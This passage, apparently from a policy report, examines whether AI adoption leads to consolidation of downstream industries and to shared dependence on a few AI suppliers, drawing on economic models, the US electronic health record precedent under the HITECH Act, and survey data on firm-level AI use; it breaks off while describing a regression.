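# AI Adoption, Market Consolidation and the Safety of Shared Systems

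## How AI might concentrate the industries that use it

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on models built by other companies. Hospitals, accounting firms and banks, for example, pay for access to these models and use them to process clinical notes, invoices or customer calls. Economists call such industries downstream markets, while the upstream industry develops the models and supplies the chips and data centres they run on. Whether AI will leave downstream markets with fewer and larger firms is an economic question, but it also becomes a safety question if the remaining firms all depend on the same few AI suppliers, because a fault at one supplier could then affect most of an industry at once.

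It is unclear whether AI will concentrate the industries that use it. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background paper for competition authorities, describes ways AI could increase or reduce concentration. AI can do work that a small firm could not afford to hire staff for, which lowers the size a firm has to reach before it can compete. But large firms can more easily pay the upfront cost of fitting AI into their operations, and they tend to have more of their own data for adapting a model. In 2024, 39% of large firms in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, reported using AI, compared with 12% of small ones. This difference doesn't show that AI gives large firms a cost advantage, because a firm with forty departments is more likely than a firm with one to have someone using AI, whether or not it saves money.

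### The argument as five claims

The case for worry runs as follows:

1. AI lowers costs more for large firms than for small ones. This opens a cost gap, meaning a difference in cost per unit between firms that have adopted the technology and firms that have not.
2. The cost gap leads to acquisitions, as firms with lower costs buy firms with higher ones.
3. The merged firms standardise on a few AI suppliers.
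4. Leaving those suppliers becomes costly, to the point where the cost outweighs the gain from a better one (vendor lock-in).
5. Errors and outages then strike many organisations together, and become harder to oversee.

Any of these can fail independently of the others. Small firms might gain more from AI than large ones. The OECD paper recounts a 2023 experiment in which Noy and Zhang gave business-writing tasks to 444 professionals, some with ChatGPT and some without. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, and the less skilled participants gained most. If the pattern carried over from workers to firms, a small practice with inexperienced staff would catch up. That is far from certain, because a firm's costs depend on much more than how fast its people write.

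A cost gap can also concentrate an industry without acquisitions. The firm with lower costs may cut its prices until rivals go out of business, which leaves no deal for an authority to review. Or rivals may buy the same AI a year later and close the gap before anyone has arranged a takeover. Falling AI prices make it more plausible that rivals will catch up. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026, includes an index showing that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% in a little over two years. But according to the brief, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) process far more text per task, so the bill for using AI heavily may rise even as the unit price drops.

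When two companies merge, their software does not automatically merge too. A hospital group may run the systems it inherited for years, and a bank may deliberately split work between several models. Firms also nominally have more choice. The OECD brief counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. How hard it is to switch depends on how a firm uses a model. A firm that reaches a model through a standard programming interface may need little more than new settings and a round of testing. For a firm that has adapted a model to its own files and rebuilt its procedures around it, switching is closer to replacing a core computer system.

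The last claim combines problems that can occur separately. Everyone notices an outage within minutes, while a shared error of judgement may go unnoticed for months. Dependence on a few suppliers also doesn't obviously make oversight harder, since an inspector can examine three suppliers more thoroughly than three hundred, and a supplier's correction reaches all its customers at once. Concern about oversight needs a more specific basis, such as customers having too little bargaining power to demand access to the supplier's tests, or there being no independent system left to compare results against.

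If each of the five claims is 80% likely to be true, given the ones before it, the whole chain is about 33% likely (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative, but moderate doubts compound quickly. The safety conclusion does not depend on the whole chain, because small firms that never merge may still all choose the same model. Evidence that AI is not causing mergers would therefore refute the economic argument but leave much of the safety concern in place.

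### Users, suppliers and models

That possibility is easy to miss because people use the word "concentration" for several different situations. In economics, concentration usually means the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, whatever the cause. Consolidation is a narrower term for a fall in the number of independent firms through acquisition, merger or exit. Both terms can describe the firms that use AI or the firms that sell it, but neither describes how similar the AI models are.

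Suppose one group owns every hospital in a region, but its radiology, pharmacy and billing departments each use a different company's AI. Concentration among AI users is then about as high as it can be, and patients have no other hospital to choose, but no single model can fail across the whole group.

If one company sold AI to all of a country's several thousand accounting firms and trained a separate model on each firm's own files, the concentration would be among suppliers. The accountants would compete as before, and their models might well make mistakes on different cases, but an outage at the supplier would stop work at every firm.

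A thousand independent clinics could all run the same freely downloadable model on computers rented from dozens of competing hosting companies. Neither the clinics nor the hosts would be concentrated, but if the model misread a certain kind of rash, it would misread it in all thousand clinics. Researchers call this reliance on a single model algorithmic monoculture.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the usual measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. With shares in per cent, it ranges from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. If the thousand clinics each have 0.1% of their market, its HHI is 10, which indicates an extremely competitive market. The market of the accountants' sole supplier has an HHI of 10,000. But calculating the HHI for the clinics or for the hosts would not reveal that the clinics share a model.

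Supplier concentration also differs between layers of the AI supply chain. According to the OECD brief, eight developers now each offer the best available performance at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a lead typically lasts a few months. Further upstream, three cloud companies held 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia held about 90% of the market for the graphics chips that AI runs on. A bank that spreads its work across four model developers may still depend on one company's data centres.

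### Electronic health records and the HITECH Act

AI is too new for anyone to have watched the five claims play out from start to finish, but US hospitals went through something similar with an earlier technology, the electronic health record (EHR). Hospitals and clinics use this software to keep patient records, orders and notes. Doctors order tests and medicines through it, and it may warn them when two drugs interact. Researchers who track adoption set a fairly high bar for what counts as an EHR. *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* requires even a "basic" EHR to have functions in several areas, such as medication lists, test results and patient demographics.

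Only 9.4% of US hospitals had an electronic health record system in 2008, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. In *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*, an April 2009 guide for lawmakers, the Congressional Research Service listed the main obstacles as high costs, weak financial incentives and a lack of interoperability (the ability of systems from different suppliers to exchange and use each other's data). Congress had passed the Act two months earlier as part of that year's economic stimulus law.

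The Act worked through Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers mainly older people. From 2011 a hospital that made "meaningful use" of a certified EHR could receive $2 million plus $200 for each patient discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th. Medicare then scaled this amount by the share of the hospital's patients it covered. The hospital received the full sum in its first year, then 75%, 50% and 25% in the following three. A separate scheme paid doctors up to $44,000 each over five years.

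The formula did not favour size. Before scaling, a hospital with 23,000 discharges a year qualified for about $6.4 million in its first year, or $277 per discharge. A hospital with 1,000 discharges qualified for $2 million, or $2,000 per discharge. The catch for a small hospital was timing, because Medicare paid only those that already met the standard, and they had to find the money for the system first. (Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, could also pay for the work of adopting or upgrading one.)

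Penalties followed in fiscal 2015. Medicare raises its hospital rates a little each year, and a hospital without meaningful use stood to lose a quarter of that increase in 2015, half in 2016 and three-quarters from 2017 on. At the three-quarters penalty, a 3% increase would shrink to 0.75%. Medicare has since stopped paying the incentives but kept the penalties, according to CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. The scheme is now called Promoting Interoperability, and CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide for Eligible Hospitals* (2026) still sets the penalty at three-quarters of the annual increase.

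The "meaningful use" requirement was meant to stop hospitals from collecting money for software they didn't use. The Act defined it loosely. A hospital had to use a certified EHR in a meaningful manner, including to exchange health information, and report quality measures through it. CMS (2010) turned this into 24 objectives for hospitals, of which 14 were compulsory and hospitals could defer up to five. Two later stages were to be more demanding. Some objectives were mundane. The Alabama Department of Public Health's *Stage 1*, a summary sheet for hospitals, lists an up-to-date record of current diagnoses for 80% of admitted patients, and height, weight and blood pressure for half of those aged two and over. Even so, the hospitals' trade body, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2010), feared that the requirements "may be out of reach for many of America's hospitals".

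Most hospitals adopted electronic health records anyway. Adoption had reached 83.8% by 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted only about 70% by 2019 with the Act, and 45% without it. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* (Barker, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tenfold rise since 2009. That figure is rough because the data cover one kind of system up to 2013 and federally certified systems from 2014, but the increase itself is not in doubt.

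### How far the precedent carries

Hospitals are a useful case because researchers can study technology, mergers, suppliers and switching costs together in one industry, using more than fifteen years of data. The American Hospital Association has surveyed hospitals about their software every year since 2008. Over the same period, many hospitals merged, one vendor (Epic) came to lead the market, and changing systems proved expensive.

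*Financialization through Health IT, Part I* (Batt and Appelbaum, 2025), published by the Washington think tank CEPR, explicitly likens today's debate over medical AI to the hopes for health records thirty years ago. According to the report, the deadlines set off "a rush to adopt" that favoured established vendors, who then charged high prices and obstructed the exchange of data. The report also points out that the law called for interoperable systems but set no penalty for buying ones that were not.

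If they are right, the precedent is weaker in one respect than it looks, because a rush to meet government deadlines is a different cause of supplier concentration from a cost advantage. The government paid hospitals to adopt EHRs, through an incentive programme that AHA (2017) puts at $27 billion, and then penalised those that did not. The payments clearly sped up adoption. Adler-Milstein and Jha compared hospitals that could receive them with hospitals that could not. Among eligible hospitals, adoption had been growing by 3.2 percentage points a year, and after the payments began it grew by 14.2, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference between the two increases attributes about 7.8 points a year to the Act. This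 is an estimate and not the result of a clean experiment, since the two groups were different sorts of institution, but the technology probably did not spread on its merits alone.

Some governments subsidise AI. The OECD paper describes an Indian programme of about $1.2 billion for shared computing capacity, a dataset platform and home-grown models. The programme makes AI cheaper to obtain, but it doesn't cut a hospital's income for going without it.

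The argument about AI depends on the technology saving money and on large firms saving more, but EHRs may have favored large hospitals for a different reason. Batt and Appelbaum find that EHRs improved billing and internal communication but did not necessarily reduce costs, and that smaller hospitals struggled to pay for installing and maintaining them. On that reading, large hospitals could bear the expense more easily, and a small hospital might have looked for a buyer because it could not afford the software, even if the software saved neither of them money. AI could put the same pressure on small firms if customers or regulators came to expect it, but that mechanism would differ from the one in the first claim.

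### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of study covers all five claims. Economic models can show when a firm with lower costs would do better to buy a rival than to undercut it, though not whether those conditions hold in accounting or banking. Company data show which firms adopt AI and how they fare afterwards, but firms that were already growing adopt more technology of every kind, so AI's own effect is hard to isolate. Deal records establish who bought whom. The buyer's stated reasons are less reliable because investors currently like to hear about AI.

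Hospital studies come closest to showing cause and effect, but they cover only one industry under one subsidy. The strongest of them are merger retrospectives, which compare how prices, quality or costs changed after a merger with the changes at similar hospitals that did not merge.

To study safety, researchers can give many models the same questions and count how often they fail on the same ones, but test questions don't reproduce the conditions of a working clinic. Incident reports prove that failures have spread through a shared supplier and give some idea of how far. They over-represent outages, which are easy to notice, because a shared misjudgement may never be reported. Surveys record what organisations say they check, and regulations set out what they must check. The current Medicare programme, for example, requires every hospital to confirm once a year that it has assessed its own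 EHR against eight safety guides, but it relies on the hospital's own report.

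## Economic models of a costly technology and firm size

Whether AI lowers costs more for large firms than for small ones depends heavily on how firms pay for it. Suppose a technology costs $2 million a year to own and run, regardless of how much a firm sells, and saves $4 per unit. A firm that sells 200,000 units a year would save only $800,000, so it would not adopt the technology. A firm that sells a million units would save $4 million and come out $2 million ahead. A firm would break even at 500,000 units a year ($2 million ÷ $4).

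Economists call the $2 million a fixed cost because it does not grow with output. The more a firm sells, the lower this cost is per unit. It would be $10 a unit for the small firm but is only $2 for the large one.

The large firm also has a reason to buy the small one. It already pays the $2 million, so if its system can handle another 200,000 units, the takeover saves $800,000 a year that the small firm could not have saved alone. Firms without the technology may also have a reason to merge. Two firms selling 300,000 units each cannot justify the technology separately, but together they would save $2.4 million, which is $400,000 more than it costs. This assumes that the technology works as well on the acquired business as on the buyer's own, which is optimistic for the first year or two after a takeover.

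### Chains that spread from town to town

*The Industrial Revolution in Services* (Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg, 2023) models how a costly technology changes the size of firms that must open sites wherever their customers are, such as restaurant chains and hospital groups. Each firm pays a fixed cost, F, to operate in the industry and another, f, for every local market where it opens a site. Firms differ in productivity, A. Customers regard the firms' services as similar but not identical, and σ > 1 measures how readily they switch between firms.

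Before fixed costs, a firm's profit in a town comes to D × A^(σ−1), where D stands for everything local: demand, wages, and how well the firm happens to suit the place. The firm opens a site if this profit covers f, in other words if

A ≥ (f / D)^(1/(σ−1)).

A very productive firm meets this threshold even in small towns with little demand, while a less productive one does so only in the best markets.

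A new technology then becomes available that multiplies a firm's productivity by h in every market where it operates and its firm-wide fixed cost by h^η. A higher η means a more expensive technology. The firm adopts if the total extra profit from all its markets exceeds the extra fixed cost, (h^η − 1) × F. That extra cost is the same for every firm in the industry, but the extra profit is larger for firms that already do more business.

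In a hypothetical example with σ = 3, a technology that raises productivity by 10% raises profit before fixed costs by 21% in every market (1.1² = 1.21). That adds $2.1 million a year for a chain that was earning $10 million before fixed costs, and $210,000 for one that was earning $1 million. If the technology adds $1 million to fixed costs, only the larger chain adopts it. That chain then expands, because it can now break even in towns where a site would previously have earned only 83% of its fixed cost (0.83 × 1.21 ≈ 1). When firms can choose how much to invest, the most productive ones choose the highest h, and the industry becomes more concentrated nationally.

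The Cheesecake Factory, one of the paper's examples, develops recipes in a central kitchen in California and teaches them to the managers of all its restaurants. Its headquarters staff grew from 140 in 2003 to 450 in 2018. Hospitals changed in a similar way, with multi-site organisations' share of hospital employment rising from 15% in 1977 to 62% in 2013. *New Industrial Revolution Sparked by Technology Gives Power to Service, Retail, Wholesale Industries*, a summary of the research from Princeton's school of public affairs, uses a hospital chain's medical-records system as its example of a large upfront investment that makes each additional market cheaper to serve.

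National concentration rose in these industries, but local concentration mostly fell. When a national chain opened in a small city, it usually took customers from a local firm that had dominated the market. Between 1977 and 2013, the largest local firm's share of employment in its industry fell by about 35% in the smallest cities and 20% in the largest. Measured by sales, though, the HHI rose in the largest cities. The local figures matter more than the national ones for a patient who can't travel far.

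That reassuring result depends on chains growing by opening new sites, as they do in the model. If a chain instead buys a town's only hospital, the town still has just one hospital. The paper's hospital example, Steward Health Care, began in 2010 when a private equity fund bought six Catholic hospitals in Boston. It had 38 hospitals by 2019 and filed for bankruptcy in 2024. The model also assumes that every firm sets prices by adding the same percentage to its costs, so customers in the model always share in the savings.

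### Renting the technology

Few firms own an AI model the way the opening example assumes. Suppose instead that a supplier rents out the same technology for $1 a unit and each firm spends $100,000 a year setting it up and maintaining it.

| | Owning | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Units a firm must sell for adoption to pay | 500,000 | about 33,000 |
| Yearly gain to a 200,000-unit firm that adopts alone | none (it would lose $1.2 million) | $500,000 |
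| Yearly gain on those units under a buyer that already has the technology | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| Gain from merging | $800,000 | $100,000 |

The gain from merging falls to $100,000 because the small firm no longer needs the large one to get the technology, so the takeover saves only the cost of one set-up. This holds whatever the figures are, as long as both firms rent and the small one would adopt on its own. If set-up costs $500,000 a year instead, merging is worth $500,000 a year. For rented AI, the case for merging therefore depends more on what each firm spends to make the model useful than on the price of the model itself.

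The price still matters if it is high enough. At $3.50 a unit, the small firm's saving would only just cover its set-up cost, while a firm selling a million units would do better owning the technology. Buying the small firm would then be worth $800,000 a year again. AI prices have been falling, but according to the OECD brief on AI markets, forecasts of large productivity gains assume broad access to affordable tools, which depends on suppliers continuing to face competition.

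The OECD paper on downstream markets gives examples of how AI can lower the minimum efficient scale, the size at which a firm can compete on cost with larger rivals. Small teams can use AI for customer support, compliance monitoring and demand forecasting, which used to take large workforces. A software start-up can release its first product with a handful of engineers. A firm that sells financial analysis can offer clients a chatbot by connecting to another company's model instead of training its own.

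In some cases AI replaces a fixed cost that small firms already had. Suppose every firm needs one compliance officer at $150,000 a year, and a $20,000 annual AI subscription can do the same job. Each firm saves $130,000, which is 65 cents a unit for a firm that sells 200,000 units and 6.5 cents for one that sells 2 million. A technology with a fixed cost can therefore favour small firms if it replaces a larger fixed cost.

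Customer service is a less clear case. The OECD paper quotes estimates from Teneo, which sells AI customer service systems, that an enquiry costs $0.25 to $0.50 when AI handles it and $3 to $6 when a person does. On those figures, a business with 50,000 enquiries a year would save at least $125,000. But the paper also notes that upfront costs can be considerable and that the cost per enquiry falls as volume rises. The same system could help a small firm enter the market and still leave it with higher costs than a large one.

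Small firms also have to connect AI to old software, train staff, put their data in order and protect it. The rental example depends on these set-up costs, and the OECD paper counts them among the main barriers to adoption. The paper does not establish which effect is larger. It describes its examples as illustrative and says that comprehensive data on firms entering and leaving markets remain limited.

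### A hump in concentration

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an August draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models a whole economy in which firms can rent as much AI as they want at the going price. To do so, they must first pay a fixed cost of adoption, which covers things like reorganising production and training employees. This cost rises in proportion to a firm's productivity. Even so, adoption is profitable only above a certain level of productivity, so the adopters are the larger firms.

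When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it use more, which lowers their costs further and lets them take customers from firms that don't. The paper calls this the usage channel, and it raises concentration. Cheaper AI also makes adoption profitable for some smaller firms, which then win customers back from the largest. This is the adoption channel, and it lowers concentration.

The usage channel is stronger at first. While AI is expensive, only a few very productive firms use it, and a small price cut leads few others to start. As the price drops, the productivity level at which adoption pays off falls towards the middle of the range, where there are many more firms, so each further price cut brings in more of them. Concentration, which the paper measures as the sales share of the largest 10% of firms, therefore rises and then falls, peaking when about 15% of firms have adopted. The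 Census Bureau survey the paper uses puts adoption past that peak, at about 18% of US businesses between November 2025 and January 2026, so the paper concludes that further adoption should reduce concentration.

The hump also appears if adoption spreads because the fixed cost falls, but for a different reason. Existing users have already paid that cost and gain almost nothing directly from the fall. At first, new adopters are still among the largest 10% of firms, and their growth adds to that group's share. Later adopters come from outside the group and take sales from it.

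Markups, the percentage by which prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit, need not fall when concentration does. In this model, larger firms have higher markups because their customers are less sensitive to price. With the paper's parameter values, a firm of roughly average output has a markup of about 16%, and a firm with twice that output has one of about 20%. A falling AI price keeps lowering costs for all adopters, who take sales from non-adopters and raise their markups as they grow. The largest 10% of firms can therefore lose market share to mid-sized adopters while a growing share of the economy's sales goes to firms whose markups have risen. If a falling fixed cost drives adoption instead, the average markup eventually falls along with concentration, because small firms with low markups gain sales and large firms get no further cost reductions. Firooz and colleagues think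 the falling price of AI has been the main driver so far, because markups in their data have kept rising with AI use.

A fall in measured concentration would therefore not prove that customers are getting the full benefit of lower costs. Discouraging AI would not necessarily help either. In the model, a tax on AI users' revenue at first raises concentration, while a subsidy of about 3% lowers it and gives the highest overall welfare.

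### How much the 15% figure can bear

The turning point comes from how Firooz and colleagues fitted their model to US data. They took 13 parameters from earlier studies or assumed them, and chose the other five so that the model would reproduce five facts, such as the share of jobs that require AI skills and the higher pay of skilled workers. They used the price of graphics chips as the price of AI. The fitted model matches the data well but not exactly, with 15.2% of firms using AI compared with 18% in the survey.

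The peak is also at about 15%, so the model puts today's economy almost exactly at the top of the hump. The economy looks as though it has passed the top only if one compares the survey's figure with the model's peak. Fairly small changes to the assumptions might put it on the rising side. The paper still finds a hump when it measures concentration by the largest 1% of firms, and when it lets firms improve AI with their own data. The second result counts in the model's favour, since data is the advantage people most often expect large firms to have.

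A more serious problem is that the model's firms are too similar in size. In the model, the adopters are exactly the firms above the cut-off. These are the largest 15.2% of firms, yet they have only 33.8% of employment. In the US economy, the largest 15% of firms employ the great majority of workers. The survey's numbers (18% of firms, with 32% of employment) make sense only if many large firms have not adopted and many small ones have. With a realistic spread of sizes, newly adopting small firms would have much less weight relative to the largest firms, and the turning point might come considerably later.

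The definition of adoption is also unclear. The paper cites a survey of executives, covering the same months, that found about 70% of firms actively using AI. A shop that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot may count as an adopter, even though its costs have hardly changed.

The main limitation for the argument about acquisitions is that the model fixes the number of firms using or not using AI. Firms grow and shrink but never merge, close or start up, so the model describes concentration and not consolidation. AI suppliers can enter freely, and each adopter uses a blend of all their products. With the paper's parameters, going from two equally good suppliers to eight would halve the effective price of AI even if none of them cut its own price. The number of frontier suppliers in the real market has grown that much, though the OECD brief still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".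 Because adopters in the model buy from every supplier, they cannot be locked in to one, so the model leaves out the possibility that they all end up depending on the same few.

### Buying a rival, outgrowing it or waiting

A firm with lower costs can either buy its rivals or undercut them. In the earlier example of a technology that firms own, suppose both firms earned $2 a unit before it arrived. The million-unit firm could pay the small firm's owners the full value of their existing profits and still gain the $800,000 a year in savings. It could instead cut its price to take the small firm's customers without paying the owners, but it would earn less on its own million units. With these numbers, undercutting is more profitable than buying only if a price cut of less than about 33 cents wins over all the rival's customers.

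If the small firm is in another town, the large one can open there and undercut it without lowering its prices at home, which is how firms grow in Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's model. Acquisition is therefore most attractive when the two firms already compete for the same customers, but competition authorities are also most likely to oppose those mergers.

*The Q-Theory of Mergers* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2002) treats takeovers as a market in used equipment. A buyer applies its own technology to everything it acquires. If the buyer produces z₁ per unit of capital and the target, which has capital K₂, produces z₂ per unit, the merger raises output by (z₁ − z₂) × K₂. The $800,000 in the example comes from the same calculation ($4 × 200,000). If all firms were equally productive, a merger would add no output, so no mergers would happen in the model.

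Buying another company also has a fixed cost, so in the model a firm invests directly when it wants to grow a little and buys other firms when it wants to grow a lot. US listed companies behaved this way between 1971 and 2000. Acquisitions exceeded direct investment once a firm was roughly doubling its capacity in a year. By 1998 they did so once investment reached only half of a firm's existing capital, perhaps because takeovers had become easier.

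In this model, the least productive firms either close or sell themselves, and their owners receive the same amount either way. In practice, whether owners get more by selling probably depends on what the firm can offer a buyer. A hospital with a licence, a building and a medical staff is hard to replicate, so a buyer may pay well for it even if it loses money. A bookkeeping practice has less to offer if its clients can leave at a month's notice.

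Closures may also come before takeovers. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2008), in *Mergers as Reallocation*, use a related model to show that exits should run ahead of mergers while a new technology spreads. They found this pattern more clearly from 1890 to 1930, when electricity and the combustion engine spread, than in the computer age from 1970 to 2000. If AI follows the older pattern, a lack of takeovers in its first few years would be weak evidence against a later wave. The length of such a wave may vary by industry. *Mergers and Technological Change* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2001) found that merger waves are shorter where firms can easily start up and close, a condition that fits accounting better than hospitals.

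For a cost gap to lead to mergers, buyers also need financing. The idea that mergers follow disturbances to an industry goes back at least to Gort (1969), and Mitchell and Mulherin (1996) linked clusters of takeovers within industries to technological, economic and regulatory shocks. *What drives merger waves?* (Harford, 2005) reviews this work and adds that a shock sets off a wave only when capital is easy to raise. Harford looked at bids of at least $50 million from 1981 to 2000 and searched each industry for two-year periods with more bids than chance would explain. He found 35 waves in 28 industries, averaging 34 bids each, against about 8 in an ordinary two-year period. Changes in sales, employment and profitability were unusually large just before the waves, but they predicted a wave only when credit was also cheap.

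Harford also collected the reasons that news reports gave at the time. They included information technology or the internet in several industries, including banking and wholesale trade in 1996. Many of the other waves had little to do with a cost gap. Health care providers merged from 1996 to gain bargaining power against HMOs, the insurers that limit which doctors and hospitals a patient can use. Machinery makers merged because their large customers wanted fewer suppliers, and many small firms disappeared in roll-ups, where one owner buys small firms in the same trade and combines them. Anyone who finds a burst of mergers in an industry adopting AI would have to rule out explanations like these.

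High share prices are another explanation for merger waves. On the behavioural view, managers buy other companies because they can pay with overvalued shares or because they like running larger firms, and the mergers need not improve efficiency. Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu (2005), in *The determinants of merger waves*, tested both kinds of theory and found some support for each, but more for the behavioural one. Harford came to the opposite conclusion, partly because cash purchases of single divisions also rise during waves, and a manager who only wants to spend overvalued shares has no reason to make them. The same check would be useful for AI. If firms with better technology were buying individual offices or departments for cash, that would suggest a real cost gap, whereas a wave made up almost entirely of share swaps would suggest that high share prices were driving the mergers.

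## Company data on AI adoption and market concentration

In the United States, large firms are nearly twice as likely as small ones to use AI. The best source on this is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks a rotating group of 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. AI use was 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% among those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% among those with 50 to 99. Below 50 employees, size made almost no difference. Every group was between 21% and 24%, and firms with one to four employees (23.3%) were slightly ahead of firms with five to nineteen.

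The AI use rate for all US employers rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Older figures look much lower, mainly because the Census Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function. In October 2026, an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, but this seems to have made little difference (24.6% before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%).

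### Is the gap closing?

Across the OECD, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023 (OECD, 2026). *SME AI adoption gap widens*, by the small-business research association ICSB, breaks the increase down by firm size. Small firms in these statistics usually have 10 to 49 employees, and large ones 250 or more.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 7% | 17.5% |
| Medium-sized firms | 13.6% | 29.5% |
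| Large firms | 30.4% | 52.1% |

The gap in AI adoption between large and small firms widened from 23 to 35 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 4.3 to 3.0. Medium-sized firms in 2025 were roughly where large firms had been in 2023, about two years behind, and small firms were further behind. For the argument about takeovers, this delay probably matters more than the gap or the ratio, because a buyer gains little from acquiring a rival that will soon have the same technology.

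In the US, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% at the start of 2026 to 40.7% in October. On the same six-survey basis, the rate for all employers, most of them small, rose from about 18% to 23%. The gap between the two rates grew by about five percentage points, but their ratio hardly changed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant increase among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December and May, so most of their growth came over the summer, later than at large firms.

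Europe has a wider gap. About 55% of large EU firms and 17% of small ones used AI in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. The gap varies widely by country. The ratio of larger firms' adoption rate to smaller firms' runs from 1.67 in the US to 4.72 in Italy, according to OECD figures reproduced in *The SME AI adoption blueprint* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry. The first national figures for 2026 show fast growth. In Germany, Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports a rise from 26% to 37% of firms in a year. In Finland, the share reached 55%, and 83% among firms with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Small firms are still far behind in Latvia, where 15.3% of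 them use AI compared with 62.9% of large firms, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

Gaps like these are normal for business software. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* reports that in 2025, 89% of large EU firms and 41% of small ones used enterprise resource planning software, which runs things like purchasing and accounts. For business intelligence software, which analyses company data, the figures were 69% and 11%. The gaps for these two older technologies are wider than the 38-point gap for AI, so the AI gap alone doesn't show that AI favours large firms more than earlier technologies did.

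### From using AI to having lower costs

Surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI. At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau's figure was 18% of firms. A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that firms employing 78% of the workforce had adopted it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, attributes much of the difference to large firms, which adopt AI at higher rates and count for more when firms are weighted by number of employees. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey by employment and gets only 32%, so weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. Most of the rest presumably comes from differences in who answers and what they count as use. Allen also suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to say they use AI.

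*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports firms' answers to extra questions about AI that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms using AI, 64% had changed nothing about the business in order to use it, 15% had trained existing staff and 15% had built new workflows. Among those using generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), 85% used it to write or edit documents and emails, and 13% used it for coding. Only a tenth of the firms using AI said it had performed a task that an employee used to do.

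Most firms (95.7%) reported that AI had no effect on their total employment in the previous six months, and the answers were similar across firm sizes. This is fairly strong evidence against large payroll savings up to early 2026. It is weaker evidence against a fall in cost per unit, since a firm can also lower that by producing more with the same staff.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If costs fell by the same proportion, a firm that spends $10 million a year would save about $140,000. Bringing a saving of that size to another firm would hardly justify the expense and disruption of taking it over.

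Averages could hide a cost gap between firms that use AI heavily and firms that use it lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Firms that used it more widely tended to perform better commercially and were more likely to have cut jobs because of it. A cost advantage from AI could explain both, but successful firms may simply have more money to spend on AI. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, also found a link between AI adoption and output per worker. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, which generally take more work to install than a chatbot.

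Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI* covers an OECD survey in which 61% of small and medium-sized firms used at least one application that included AI. The OECD classed 76% of these users as novices, who rely on basic tools for isolated tasks, and only 3.6% as "champions", who had integrated AI broadly. Three-quarters of the firms surveyed used off-the-shelf AI.

Firms also tend to underestimate AI use among their rivals. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that around 80% of firms in a December 2025 euro-area survey underestimated how many similar firms used AI, by 18 percentage points on average. An owner who doesn't realise that competitors have adopted AI is unlikely to sell the business because of their adoption.

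### Concentration before and after 2019

The evidence that AI makes industries more concentrated comes mostly from before ChatGPT. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) used employees' CVs to estimate the share of each US listed company's staff who worked on AI, and compared changes in that share with changes in sales between 2010 and 2018. Large firms were more likely to invest in AI and grew more from it, and industries with larger increases in the share of AI workers became more concentrated. However, the growth came mainly from new products, which is a different mechanism from the cost gap that is supposed to lead to acquisitions.

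Firooz and colleagues repeated the industry comparison with job advertisements and extended it to 2025. Their data come from Lightcast, a company that collects postings from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. They searched the postings for AI-related keywords and calculated the share of AI jobs in each of nearly 90 narrowly defined industries. They then estimated

change in log HHI = β × change in AI job share + sector effects + controls + error.

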